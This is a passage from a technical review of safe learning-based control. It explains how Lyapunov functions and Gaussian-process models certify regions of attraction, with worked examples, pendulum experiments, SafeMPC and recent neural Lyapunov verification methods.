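Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) had already solved the problem for a fixed policy in continuous time, in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*. In continuous time, the rate at which $V$ changes depends linearly on the unknown error, so the GP gives the distribution of this rate directly. In discrete time, $V$ is evaluated at an uncertain next state and its value generally has no simple distribution, so the 2017 algorithm uses the cruder bound with $L_V$.

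### From a grid to every state

The decrease condition has to hold at infinitely many states, but a computer can check only finitely many. The algorithm covers the state space with a grid that has a point within a distance $\tau$ of every state. It checks a stricter version of the condition at the grid points.

The paper's Theorem 2 concerns a policy $\pi$ and the level set $\mathcal V(c)$, which contains all states with $V(x)\le c$. Suppose that every grid point $x$ in this set passes the check

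$$U_n\big(x,\pi(x)\big)<V(x)-L_{\Delta V}\,\tau,\qquad L_{\Delta V}=L_VL_F(L_\pi+1)+L_V .$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $V(F(x,\pi(x)))<V(x)$ holds at every state in the level set except the target, and the level set is a region of attraction.

The margin $L_{\Delta V}\tau$ covers everything that can change between a grid point and a state at distance $\tau$. The value of $V$ at the state itself can differ by $L_V\tau$. The policy's action can differ by $L_\pi\tau$, so state and action together move by up to $(L_\pi+1)\tau$. The next state then moves by up to $L_F$ times as much, and its value by up to $L_V$ times as much again. If the guaranteed fall at the grid point exceeds the sum of these changes, $V$ also falls at the neighbouring state. (For a state near the edge of the level set, the nearest grid point may lie just outside, so a careful program checks those points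 too.)

A policy whose output changes steeply with the state needs a larger margin, so high-gain policies are harder to certify even if they stabilise the system well.

### The check in numbers

Suppose the state is a single number between −1 and 1, and the model predicts the next state as $1.2x+u$. Without control, the state would grow by 20 per cent at every step. The policy $u=-0.7x$ changes the predicted next state to $0.5x$. Suppose also that the prediction is wrong by at most 0.1 and that the system with this policy has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. Take $V=x^2$ and $\tau=0.01$.

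On this range the slope of $x^2$ is at most 2, so the upper bound after the step is $0.25x^2+2\cdot0.1$. The margin is $(2\cdot0.5+2)\cdot0.01=0.03$. The check becomes

$$0.25x^2+0.2<x^2-0.03,$$

which holds only if $|x|$ is greater than about 0.55. If more data reduce the prediction error to 0.01, the 0.2 becomes 0.02 and the check holds above about 0.26. (A Lipschitz constant below 1 would by itself prove convergence if the target is known to be a rest point. For a real machine the constant usually exceeds 1, so the example uses it only to calculate the margin.)

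The next table shows how the limit depends on the model and the grid.

| Largest prediction error | $\tau$ | Margin | Check holds beyond a distance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

With a poor model, a finer grid hardly helps. Once the model is good, the grid becomes the main limit.

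Two simplifications in the theorem also raise the first limit. The general formula for $L_{\Delta V}$ treats the dynamics and the policy separately and ignores that the policy counteracts the growth. With $L_F=1.2$ and $L_\pi=0.7$, it gives a margin of 0.061 instead of 0.03, which raises the limit from 0.55 to 0.59. The global constant $L_V=2$ has a larger effect, because $x^2$ is much flatter near the target than at the edge. Calculating the worst next value directly, as $(0.5|x|+0.1)^2$, lowers the limit from 0.55 to 0.31.

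### Why the check always fails near the target

The check fails at the target, where $V$ is zero, because passing would require an upper bound below −0.03 and $V$ is never negative. It fails for the same reason at every grid point where $V(x)$ is no larger than the margin, which in the example means every point within 0.17 of the target. Even a perfectly known system that jumps to the target in a single step would fail there. A finer grid shrinks this region but never removes it.

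Model error also enlarges the core, and a finer grid cannot remove this effect. With an error of up to 0.1, a true next state of $0.5x+0.1$ is consistent with the data. That system would settle at 0.2 instead of the target, so the decrease condition may actually be false within 0.2 of the target.

Theorem 2 requires the check to hold at every grid point of the level set, including those in the core, so without a remedy the algorithm could never certify anything. One remedy is to use the initial safe set. If the engineer already knows that the system converges from every state in a small level set, the check only has to hold between the edge of that set and the edge of the larger one. A trajectory that starts between the two edges moves inwards until it enters the initial set, and converges from there.

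The initial set has to cover the whole core. Suppose it contains only the states up to 0.3. With a prediction error of 0.1, the check fails between 0.3 and 0.55, so the algorithm cannot certify anything new, even though the check passes from 0.55 to 1. The algorithm first has to collect data inside the initial set until the error just outside the set is below 0.019. Further out, the check passes with larger errors, up to 0.36 at the edge of the range. A modest improvement of the model near the target can therefore allow the algorithm to certify a large region at once.

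Berkenkamp and colleagues chose this remedy in 2017. They start the upper bound for the initial state-action pairs at $V(x)-L_{\Delta V}\tau$, so that these pairs count as having passed. Near the target this value is negative, so it cannot be a true bound on $V$. Treating the pairs as safe is justified only by the assumption that the initial policy is safe there. That assumption covers only the initial policy's own actions, so a new policy must either keep those actions in the core or be proved safe in some other way.

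The other remedy is to exclude the core and accept a weaker guarantee. In the example, a system that starts within 0.55 of the target is at most $0.5\cdot0.55+0.1\approx0.38$ away after one step. It therefore stays in the core once it enters, although it may never settle at the target. For a balancing pendulum, staying within a fraction of a degree is usually good enough. Staying close may also be all that anyone can prove, since Berkenkamp and colleagues noted in the fixed-policy study that convergence cannot be proved unless the target is an exact rest point of the real system.

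### Changing the policy

For a given state, several actions may pass the check. The theoretical algorithm chooses the policy with the largest certified level set:

$$(\pi_n,c_n)=\arg\max_{\pi,\,c}\; c\quad\text{such that }(x,\pi(x))\text{ passes the check at every grid point } x\in\mathcal V(c).$$

The maximum runs over all policies with a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_\pi$. Write $\mathcal R_{\pi}$ for the true region of attraction under a policy $\pi$. Theorem 3 then guarantees, under the same premises as Theorem 2, that

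$$\mathbb P\big[\mathcal V(c_n)\subseteq\mathcal R_{\pi_n}\ \text{for all } n\ge1\big]\ge1-\delta .$$

Every level set certified during the campaign probably lies inside the true region of attraction of the policy in use at the time. The learner can change the policy any number of times without adding to the risk, because the model's bounds hold for all actions at once.

Finding this best policy is intractable in general. The practical version of the algorithm therefore adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a neural network by gradient descent to minimise

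$$\sum_{x}\Big[r\big(x,\pi_\theta(x)\big)+\rho\,J\big(\mu_{n-1}(x,\pi_\theta(x))\big)+\kappa\Big(U_n\big(x,\pi_\theta(x)\big)-V(x)+L_{\Delta V}\tau\Big)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the cost of one step, $J$ is the estimated cost of all later steps, and $\rho$ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. The $r$ and $J$ terms favour policies that perform well. The last term, with weight $\kappa$, favours policies that pass the check by a wide margin. It also discourages steep policies, because $L_{\Delta V}$ increases with $L_\pi$.

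Even if gradient descent produces a bad policy, this does not endanger the machine, because the algorithm calculates the certified level set after fixing the new policy and collects data only inside that set. If the level set has shrunk, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy.

### Trying other actions

To improve the policy, the learner needs to know what other actions would do. It may try an action $u$ in state $x$ if the pair belongs to

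$$S_n=\big\{(x,u):\ x\in\mathcal V(c_n),\ U_n(x,u)\le c_n\big\}.$$

An exploratory action may violate the decrease condition and raise $V$, provided the next state is still in the certified level set, because the current policy can then bring the system back.

In the example, suppose the algorithm has certified the states up to 0.6, so $c_n=0.36$, and the prediction error for the actions considered is at most 0.01. At the edge, $x=0.6$, the policy's action is −0.42. The learner may try any action for which $(0.72+u)^2+0.02\le0.36$, so $u$ must lie between about −1.30 and −0.14. It may not choose $u=0$, because the state would grow to 0.72. At the target, the learner may push the system out to 0.5, although this raises $V$ from 0 to 0.25. If the error bound were 0.1, the permitted actions at the edge would run only from −1.12 to −0.32.

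The algorithm picks the permitted pair for which the next value of $V$ is most uncertain. It drives the system there and switches to the current policy whenever another action might take the system out of the level set.

The paper's Theorem 4 covers exploration as well as safety. It adds the following premises to those of Theorem 2:

- The RKHS norm of $g$ is at most $B$, for a differentiable kernel.
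- The measurement noise is sub-Gaussian with noise level $R$, and the confidence width is $\beta_n=B+4R\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)}$.
- The learner chooses from a finite list of actions, always measures at the most uncertain permitted pair, and can reach every state in the certified level set.
- The algorithm enlarges its sets by extrapolating from known pairs with the Lipschitz constants, as the original SafeOpt does.

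For comparison, the theorem uses an ideal cautious learner that knows the next value of $V$ up to an error of $\varepsilon$ at every pair it can try safely. This learner works out which further pairs satisfy the decrease condition, chooses the policy with the largest level set, adds every pair that must lead back into that set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Call the result $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$, where $S_0$ contains the initial safe states with the initial policy's actions. Let $q$ be the number of components of the state, and let $n^*$ be the smallest positive integer with

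$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}}\ge\frac{C\,q\,L_V^2\,\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad C=\frac{8}{\ln(1+1/R^2)} .$$

(The printed theorem divides by $L_V^2$. The derivation in its appendix multiplies by it, which must be right, since a steeper $V$ makes the intervals wider.) With probability at least $1-\delta$, all of the following then hold:

$$\mathcal V(c_n)\subseteq\mathcal R_{\pi_n}\quad\text{for all } n\ge1,$$

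$$F(x,u)\in\mathcal R_{\pi_n}\quad\text{for all }(x,u)\in S_n\text{ and all } n\ge1,$$

$$S_n\subseteq\bar R_0(S_0)\ \text{ for all } n\ge1,\qquad \bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)\subseteq S_n\ \text{ for } n\ge n^* .$$

The first line repeats Theorem 3. The second means that no permitted experiment takes the system out of the region of attraction. The third means that the learner eventually explores at least as much as the ideal learner with error $\varepsilon$, and never more than an ideal learner with exact knowledge could justify.

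The proof follows the one for SafeOpt, and the measurement budget has the same weakness. It is proportional to the number of safely reachable state-action pairs. For a system with two state components and a kernel with a prior variance of 1, even 100,000 such pairs would push the budget above 800,000 measurements for any $\varepsilon$ below $L_V\beta_{n^*}$. If the level sets of the given Lyapunov function have the wrong shape, the learner also cannot reach large parts of the true region of attraction.

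### Fifty measurements on a simulated pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to bring it back upright beyond a certain angle. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The initial policy was optimal for the rough model and therefore pushed too weakly, so it stabilised the pendulum only in a small region and performed poorly. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy performed much better, and the pendulum never fell.

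In *safe learning*, the code that accompanies the paper, the true pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kg and some friction, while the rough model assumes 0.1 kg and no friction. The motor can hold the pendulum still only up to 30 degrees. The grid has 2,001 angles and 1,501 angular velocities, about three million states in total. The initial safe set contains the states where the initial Lyapunov function is below 0.5 per cent of its maximum on the grid. This set extends about 7 per cent of the way from the target to the grid's furthest corners.

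Learning takes five rounds of ten measurements each, and the learner updates the policy after every round. It tries only the current policy's action and actions that differ from it by 2 per cent of the maximum torque. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that actions far from the current policy would rarely help enlarge the level set, because gradient descent changes the policy only gradually.

In the earlier test with a fixed policy, Berkenkamp and colleagues first calculated a region of attraction without learning, using a rough model of a similar pendulum, again with too low a mass and no friction. This region was larger than the true one and included states from which the pendulum falls. The learning algorithm started from an initial safe set of 5 degrees and 10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, its estimate lay inside the true region.

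### Where the experiment left the theory

The pendulum experiment differs from the theorems in several ways. The first three rows of the table come from the paper and the others from its code.

| In the theorems | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| A confidence width that holds for all states and all measurements at once | A fixed width of 2 |
| The policy with the largest certified level set | An approximate update by gradient descent |
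| Sets that grow by Lipschitz extrapolation, with a guarantee of full exploration | Sets read directly from the GP's bounds, without that guarantee |
| One Lyapunov function, given in advance | An estimate of the policy's future cost, recalculated after every round |
| Lipschitz constants known in advance | A constant for the dynamics calculated from the true pendulum's equations |
| A core that is safe under the initial policy | The same core, treated as safe under the new neural network |
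| A system that has to travel to each measurement | A simulator that evaluates the chosen state and action directly |

Several of these changes do not affect safety, because the check certifies a policy however the algorithm found it and works with a different Lyapunov function in each round. The fixed width does affect safety, because the theorems no longer apply, as with SafeOpt. The paper describes this choice as a high-probability condition for each state separately.

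An estimate of future cost is a natural candidate for $V$ because, without discounting, the remaining cost falls at every step by the cost of that step. The code uses a discount factor of 0.98, so the estimate falls only where one step costs more than 2 per cent of the discounted total. The check would detect a failure of this condition, so an unsuitable candidate makes the certified region smaller but not less safe.

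The last three rows concern what an engineer could repeat on a real machine. The code also sets the kernel's variances from the difference between the true model and the rough one, which nobody knows for an unfamiliar machine. The simulator can evaluate any state, so the 50 measurements do not test whether the learner can travel safely between the measured states. The experiment does confirm that the check, the policy update and the choice of actions work together when the model's bounds are realistic.

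### Staying within other limits

A pendulum inside its region of attraction can still swing past a limit on its angle. The algorithm can enforce such a limit only if the entire level set lies within that limit.

Suppose the Lyapunov function of a pendulum is

$$V=\Big(\frac{\theta}{30^\circ}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\dot\theta}{120^\circ/\mathrm s}\Big)^2,$$

and the algorithm has certified the level set with $c=1$, which includes angles of up to 30 degrees. To keep the angle below 15 degrees, the engineer has to reduce $c$ to just under 0.25. This also halves the highest permitted angular velocity from 120 to 60 degrees per second, so only a quarter of the certified area remains. The smaller set excludes some fast motions that would never have reached 15 degrees.

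Motor limits are easier to handle. In the pendulum experiment, the network's last layer cannot output a torque above the maximum, so every policy stays within this limit.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) presents SafeMPC, an algorithm that explicitly accounts for limits on states and actions. It uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The engineer supplies a safe set $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$ and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. Each plan may leave this set but must return to it after $T$ steps.

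Since the model is uncertain, the computer cannot predict a single path. It calculates a sequence of ellipsoids $R_0,R_1,\dots,R_T$ that contain the true state with high probability, where $R_0$ is the current state. Every plan has to satisfy

$$R_t\subset\mathcal X,\qquad \pi_t(R_t)\subset\mathcal U,\qquad R_T\subset\mathcal X_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\mathcal X$ contains the permitted states and $\mathcal U$ the permitted actions. If the computer finds no valid plan at some step, the system follows the rest of the previous plan and then switches to the backup controller. A system that starts in the safe set therefore always has a way back. Koller and colleagues prove that it respects all limits for its entire operation with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the model error has a known bound on its RKHS norm and the backup controller works as assumed.

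Planning further ahead lets the system explore further from the safe set, but uncertainty accumulates with each step. In the one-number system from above, with a prediction error of 0.1 and growth of 20 per cent per step, the uncertainty under a fixed sequence of actions is 0.54 after four steps and 0.74 after five. If the plan corrects deviations along the way, using the policy's gain of −0.7, the uncertainty after four steps is 0.19. SafeMPC includes such corrections in its plans.

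In the team's simulations of a pendulum, four-step plans gave the most information. With one-step plans, the pendulum could barely leave the safe set, and five-step plans were too cautious. The simulated pendulum also explored for 200 steps without a reset, which is closer to real operation than evaluating chosen states directly.

However, these simulations imposed no limits on the state, so they did not test the feature that distinguishes SafeMPC from the 2017 algorithm. They again used a fixed confidence width of 2, and they derived the safe set from the true pendulum's region of attraction. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a set is hard to find for a general system, but suggest that methods for learning regions of attraction could supply one.

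### Later extensions

More recent work mostly changes how the learner obtains its safe set and moves between measurements. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) adapts the shape of the Lyapunov function to the largest safe region instead of keeping it fixed.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves a bound on the total exploration time, not just the number of measurements, so it no longer assumes that the learner can jump directly to any state it wants to measure. The learner starts in a known safe set, which may grow but never shrinks, and collects data wherever the uncertainty exceeds a chosen level. To build the safe set, the engineer can sample many dynamics models that fit the data and compute a single Lyapunov function that works for all of them. This resembles the use of random functions in recent safe Bayesian optimisation and raises the same question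 of whether the samples represent the real machine.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) criticises earlier GP methods for treating an accurate model as the means to a large safe region. The two depend on each other, because a larger region allows new measurements that can improve the model, and a better model allows a larger region. The paper's framework, safe equilibrium exploration, therefore seeks the most accurate model and the largest region at the same time.

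*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) combines a linear model with a GP that models the remaining error. At every step, the method solves a small optimisation problem that keeps the system in a set derived from a Lyapunov function. The calculation is fast enough to run in real time. The method violated no safety limits on a polynomial test system or a process with three connected tanks, and its predictions improved as it collected data.

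Hardware experiments are harder to find for Lyapunov-based safe learning than for safe Bayesian optimisation, which was used to tune a real drone in 2015. The pendulum studies of 2016, 2017 and 2018 were all simulations, and the 2026 study of the three tanks lists hardware validation as a next step.

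## How are Lyapunov functions found and verified, and for how large a system?

The 2017 algorithm must be given a Lyapunov function, and it checks the decrease condition on a grid of states. For a pendulum, an engineer can supply the function and a computer can check the grid. For a drone or a robot arm, a suitable function is hard to find, and the grid soon becomes too large to check. Many researchers now train a neural network as the Lyapunov function and verify it with tools that prove the decrease condition for a box of states at once.

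Much of this work uses continuous time. If $\dot x=f(x)$ describes the motion under a given policy, the decrease condition is $\dot V(x)=\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0$ at every state except the target.

### Where candidates come from

Energy is the oldest candidate for a Lyapunov function, but a motor can add energy, so a controlled machine usually needs a different function. The standard choice is quadratic. Near its target, a smooth system behaves almost like a linear one, $\dot x=Ax$. If the linear system is stable, $A^{\top}P+PA=-Q$ has a solution $P$ for any positive definite matrix $Q$, and $V=x^{\top}Px$ is a Lyapunov function for the linear system.

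Take a pendulum without friction, in units that make gravity's largest torque 1 and its motion $\ddot\theta=\sin\theta+u$. With $u=-2\theta-2\dot\theta$ and $Q$ equal to the identity matrix, the equation gives

$$V=1.5\,\theta^2+\theta\dot\theta+0.5\,\dot\theta^2 .$$

With unlimited torque, this function decreases at every state. If the motor can supply only half of gravity's largest torque, the motor can follow the formula for $u$ only where $|2\theta+2\dot\theta|\le0.5$. The largest level set inside that strip reaches about 10 degrees, although the motor could hold the pendulum still at angles up to 30 degrees.

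Sum-of-squares methods, which date from around 2000, search for more general polynomials. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative, and a computer can search for such a form efficiently. For the earlier system $\dot x=-x+x^3$ with $V=\tfrac12x^2$,

$$-\dot V=(1-c)\,x^2+x^2\,(c-x^2).$$

If $c<1$, both terms are non-negative wherever $x^2\le c$, and the first is zero only at the target. This proves the decrease condition on the whole interval without checking individual states. For a polynomial of degree six, the search involves a matrix with 10 rows for two state variables, 84 for six and 455 for twelve, so the matrix grows far more slowly than a grid. But the dynamics and the policy must be polynomials, and a low-degree polynomial may fit the true region of attraction poorly.

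Another candidate Lyapunov function is the expected future cost of a policy, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used in 2017. Neural networks can also serve as candidates, and they can represent functions of almost any shape. *LLM2Cert* (2026) obtains candidates from language models and checks them with a solver or the proof assistant Lean. As with the 2017 algorithm, an unsuitable candidate does not make the result less safe.

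More flexible Lyapunov functions often certify a larger region of states. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) compared trained networks with the quadratic function of a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for a linearised model. On a pendulum, the quadratic function certified 23 per cent of the chosen box of states and the network certified 72 per cent. On a test system with three states, the figures were 0.12 per cent and 40 per cent. The networks were used with their own trained policies, so the gain is not due to the Lyapunov function alone.

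Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, made a fairer comparison by training a neural policy for the quadratic function too. On a pendulum, the best network still certified 2.5 times as much area as the quadratic function. On a vehicle following a circular path, the quadratic function certified 2.3 times as much area as the best network, so a quadratic function is worth trying before training a more complicated one.

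### Training on violations

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a policy and a neural Lyapunov function together, with a solver that searched for mistakes. In discrete time, a typical loss for $N$ sampled states is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max\big(0,-V(x_i)\big)+\max\big(0,\;V(F(x_i,\pi(x_i)))-V(x_i)+m\big)\Big],$$

where $m$ is a small safety margin. A state adds to the loss only if $V$ is negative there or fails to fall by at least $m$. The program adjusts both networks until the loss is zero, then searches the whole region for a state that still violates a condition. If it finds one, it adds this counterexample to the samples and trains again. If the solver proves that none exists, the training is finished.

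In the earlier example, the next state is $1.2x+u$, $V=x^2$ and the policy is $u=-0.7x$. Suppose the motor limits $u$ to between −0.15 and 0.15. $V$ still falls at states of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, but the search then finds 0.9, where $V$ rises because the system moves to 0.93. Retraining cannot fix this, because beyond 0.75 even the largest allowed input cannot bring the state closer to zero. The loop therefore never ends if the engineer asks for a proof on the range from −1 to 1. Asking only for −0.3 to 0.3 lets it end quickly, but certifies less than half of the range that is possible.

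A solver is too slow to run after every round of training, so recent methods usually search for violations with projected gradient ascent. This starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, while keeping it inside the region. The search is fast, but failing to find a violation doesn't prove there are none, so the solver still has to do the final check.

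The loop also needs good initial weights. Wei and colleagues first train their networks to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, because training from random weights frequently fails for systems with many states. They could not get the 2019 method to converge within a reasonable time on systems with four or more states.

The early proofs also had a gap at the target. A vehicle needs a constant steering angle to stay on a circular path. Unless the policy outputs exactly that angle when the vehicle is on the path, the target is not a rest point and the vehicle cannot settle there. The solver's check misses this error because it excludes a small region around the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found the error in the 2019 work and concluded that its convergence guarantee is unsound. *LLM2Cert* describes the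 same problem in a path-following policy from 2022. Newer designs avoid it by subtracting the network's own output at the target and adding the correct action, so the policy outputs the correct action there for any weights.

### Learning where the region ends

The training loop needs a region to work on, but nobody knows the true region of attraction in advance. An equation by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov describes it exactly. Zubov's theorem asks for a function $W$ that is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, approaches 1 at the region's edge, and satisfies

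$$\nabla W(x)\cdot f(x)=-\Psi(x)\,\big(1-W(x)\big),$$

where $\Psi$ is positive away from the target. The states with $W<1$ are then exactly the true region of attraction. For $\dot x=-x+x^3$ the solution with $\Psi=2x^2$ is $W=x^2$, since both sides equal $-2x^2(1-x^2)$. $W$ reaches 1 at −1 and 1, where the true region ends.

For most systems nobody can solve the equation by hand, but simulations provide approximate values. One solution is

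$$W(x)=\tanh\Big(a\int_0^\infty\|x(t)\|^p\,dt\Big),$$

where $x(t)$ is the path that starts at $x$, and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. The integral adds up the distance from the target over the whole return journey. If the system never returns, the integral is infinite and $W$ is 1. Li and colleagues do not simulate the whole journey. They simulate a short stretch, as little as 0.01 seconds, and use the network's current estimate of $W$ for the rest.

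Their first stage trains both networks on states inside the current estimate of the region and on states where $W$ is close to 1, because random samples would mostly miss the region. For a cart that balances a pole, the final region fills less than 1 per cent of the training box. The box starts small. The program regularly simulates the system from states inside the estimate and enlarges the box to include the furthest points of every path that returns. The second stage removes counterexamples.

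On the cart, all five training runs succeeded, and the certified region was 330 times as large as the best earlier one. When the team skipped the first stage, or kept it but sampled at random, no run passed even a test with simulated paths.

*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) extends the approach to systems with random disturbances. If the expected rate of change of $V$ is negative throughout the level set $V<c$, except at the target, a system that starts at $x_0$ in this set returns to the target without leaving the set with probability at least $1-V(x_0)/c$. This lower bound is 90 per cent where $V(x_0)$ is a tenth of $c$, and close to zero near the edge of the set. The theorem also requires the disturbance to vanish at the target, which excludes steady gusts of wind.

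### From grid points to boxes

The grid check of the 2017 algorithm works for any function with a known Lipschitz constant. With 100 points per axis, it needs $10^4$ points for two states, $10^{12}$ for six and $10^{24}$ for twelve. A computer that checks a billion points per second would take about 17 minutes for six states and 32 million years for twelve. Four states would need nine trillion points at the finer resolution of the 2017 pendulum's grid.

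A solver such as dReal checks boxes instead of points. It searches the region for a state that violates the decrease condition, using interval arithmetic to rule out violations box by box. For $\dot x=-x+x^3$ and $V=\tfrac12x^2$, the expression to check is $\dot V=-x^2+x^4$. Between 0.2 and 0.9, $x^2$ is at least 0.04 and $x^4$ is at most 0.656, so $\dot V$ is at most 0.616. The true maximum is −0.038, but this bound is too loose to show that $\dot V$ is negative because it combines the smallest $x^2$ with the largest $x^4$, which occur at different states. The solver therefore halves the box and checks each half, splitting further where needed. Plain interval arithmetic needs five pieces here before every bound is negative.

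The verifier α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds, which account for how the terms vary together. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that it breaks an expression into elementary operations, bounds each from above and below by linear functions over the current box, and combines these into one linear bound for the whole expression. The extreme value of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate. In the example, $x^2$ lies above its tangent and $x^4$ lies below the straight line between its end points. Halving the box once is then enough, with bounds of −0.008 and −0.123 for the two halves.

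This procedure of bounding, splitting and discarding is called branch and bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. In the 2025 study, verification took 3 to 4 seconds with α,β-CROWN and 2 minutes to 11 hours with dReal on six systems with two states each. The team also saved time by adjusting the level set during the check. When the program finds a counterexample near the edge or the core, it moves the boundary to exclude that state and keeps the boxes it has already proved.

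Ledesma Martin and Pauli use mixed-integer programming instead. Each unit in their networks either passes on its input or outputs zero, and the solver represents this choice exactly with a yes-or-no variable. It then looks for the largest change in $V$ in each cell of the region. If that change is negative, $V$ decreases throughout the cell, and the cell is verified. After verifying the training region, the program tries to verify one surrounding ring after another without retraining the networks. On the pendulum, this increased the best network's average certified area from 132 to 821.

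Like the grid check, all these tools have trouble near the target. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) use dReal to check everything outside a small ball around the target, and analyse the ball separately with a quadratic function of the linearised system. If a limit on the curvature of the dynamics shows that this function falls throughout a large enough neighbourhood, every path that enters the ball converges. But they estimate the curvature from densely sampled states instead of proving a limit. In one of their examples, the argument would fail if the true curvature were more than 1.54 times the largest sampled value, which dense sampling makes unlikely but cannot rule out.

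### Why splitting only delays the growth

Branch and bound uses large boxes where $V$ falls steeply and small ones only where the decrease is slight, so it needs far fewer boxes than an even grid has points. Tighter bounds reduce the number of boxes further, because larger boxes can then pass the check.

Wei and colleagues calculated how many boxes are needed in the worst case to check an expression to an accuracy of $\delta$. For a cube with sides of length 1 and $n$ states, the numbers are, up to a constant factor,

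$$P_0=\Big(\frac{\sqrt n\,K}{\delta}\Big)^{n},\qquad P_1=\Big(\frac{n\,H}{\delta}\Big)^{n/2}.$$

$P_0$ applies if the program uses only a Lipschitz constant $K$ for the expression. $P_1$ applies if it also uses the slope at the centre of each box and a bound $H$ on the curvature. With $K=H=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formulas give the following values.

| States | Boxes with a Lipschitz constant only | Boxes with slope and curvature |
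|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 160,000 |
| 6 | $2\times10^{14}$ | 216 million |
| 8 | $4\times10^{19}$ | $4\times10^{11}$ |
| 12 | $3\times10^{30}$ | $3\times10^{18}$ |

The better bounds halve the exponent's dependence on $n$, so a computer can handle roughly twice as many states for the same effort, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially. Practical runs need far fewer boxes than the worst case. With the paper's accuracy of one millionth and $H=1$, the second formula would give more than $10^{27}$ boxes for eight states, yet the check took less than ten hours.

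Splitting cannot remove the growth in the number of boxes, because some parts of the region always need small ones. The Lyapunov function decreases only slightly near the edge of the true region of attraction and around the core, so a loose bound cannot prove the decrease there. With 100 boxes per axis, a single layer around a six-dimensional cube contains about $10^{11}$ boxes.

### How far verification has come

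The next table compares recent results. The times for Wei and colleagues are for the decrease condition with their smallest networks, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The unit of an area or volume is the product of the units of all the states, so areas and volumes can be compared only between similar systems.

| System | States | Study | Time | What the study established | Dynamics |
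|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, two motor sizes | 2 | Li and colleagues (2025) | 4 s | Region with an area of 1,169 or 2,947 | Known |
| Pendulum | 2 | Ledesma Martin and Pauli | 4 min, with training | Region with an area of 821 | Known |
| Pendulum | 2 | Wei and colleagues | 0.7 s | 72% of the box | Known, with a bounded disturbance |
| Chaotic Lorenz system | 3 | Hu and colleagues | – | Decrease in a cube outside a small ball | Learned from data |
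| Third-order test system | 3 | Wei and colleagues | 1.3 s | 40% of the box | Known, with a bounded disturbance |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | Li and colleagues (2025) | 21 h | Region with a volume of 306 | Known |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | Wei and colleagues | 13 s | 5.4% of the box | Known, with a bounded disturbance |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Li and colleagues (2025) | 58 h | The drone stays in a level set; no proof of return | Known |
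| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Wei and colleagues | 8 min | Region inside a small box | Known, with a bounded disturbance |
| Robot arm | 8 | Wei and colleagues | 9.5 h | Region inside a small box | Known, with a bounded disturbance |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Li and colleagues (2025) | – | No proof; over a million simulated paths returned | Known |

In the tests by Wei and colleagues, verification time rose 38-fold from four to six states and another 68-fold from six to eight. A larger network for the Lyapunov function also takes longer to verify. For the cart, going from two layers to four raised the time from 13 to 78 seconds, but the certified share only from 5.36 to 5.43 per cent.

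The faster times are partly due to smaller regions. For the cart, Wei and colleagues certified a volume of about 0.5, whereas Li and colleagues' region is about 640 times as large. The difference is even greater for the planar drone. Wei and colleagues proved stability in a box that extends 0.4 metres to either side and 17 degrees in tilt, with a total volume of 1.5. Li and colleagues trained a policy whose estimated region has a volume of about 6.6 million. Gradient search found no counterexample in that region, but the verifier could only prove that the drone never leaves a particular level set. The two studies may not have used the same masses and motor limits, so these ratios are rough.

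The areas for pendulums should be interpreted with similar care. Ledesma Martin and Pauli extend the check to angles of up to 30 radians, nearly five full turns, so their areas can include states where the pendulum must unwind several times. Their motor is about eight times as strong as gravity, which makes the task much easier than with a weak motor.

### The drone with twelve states

A drone that moves freely in space has twelve state variables: three positions, three angles and their rates of change. The 2025 study trained a policy for it that worked consistently in simulation. However, even after prolonged retraining, a longer gradient search with more starting points often found states where the Lyapunov function did not decrease. The system therefore failed the empirical check, and the team could not attempt a proof.

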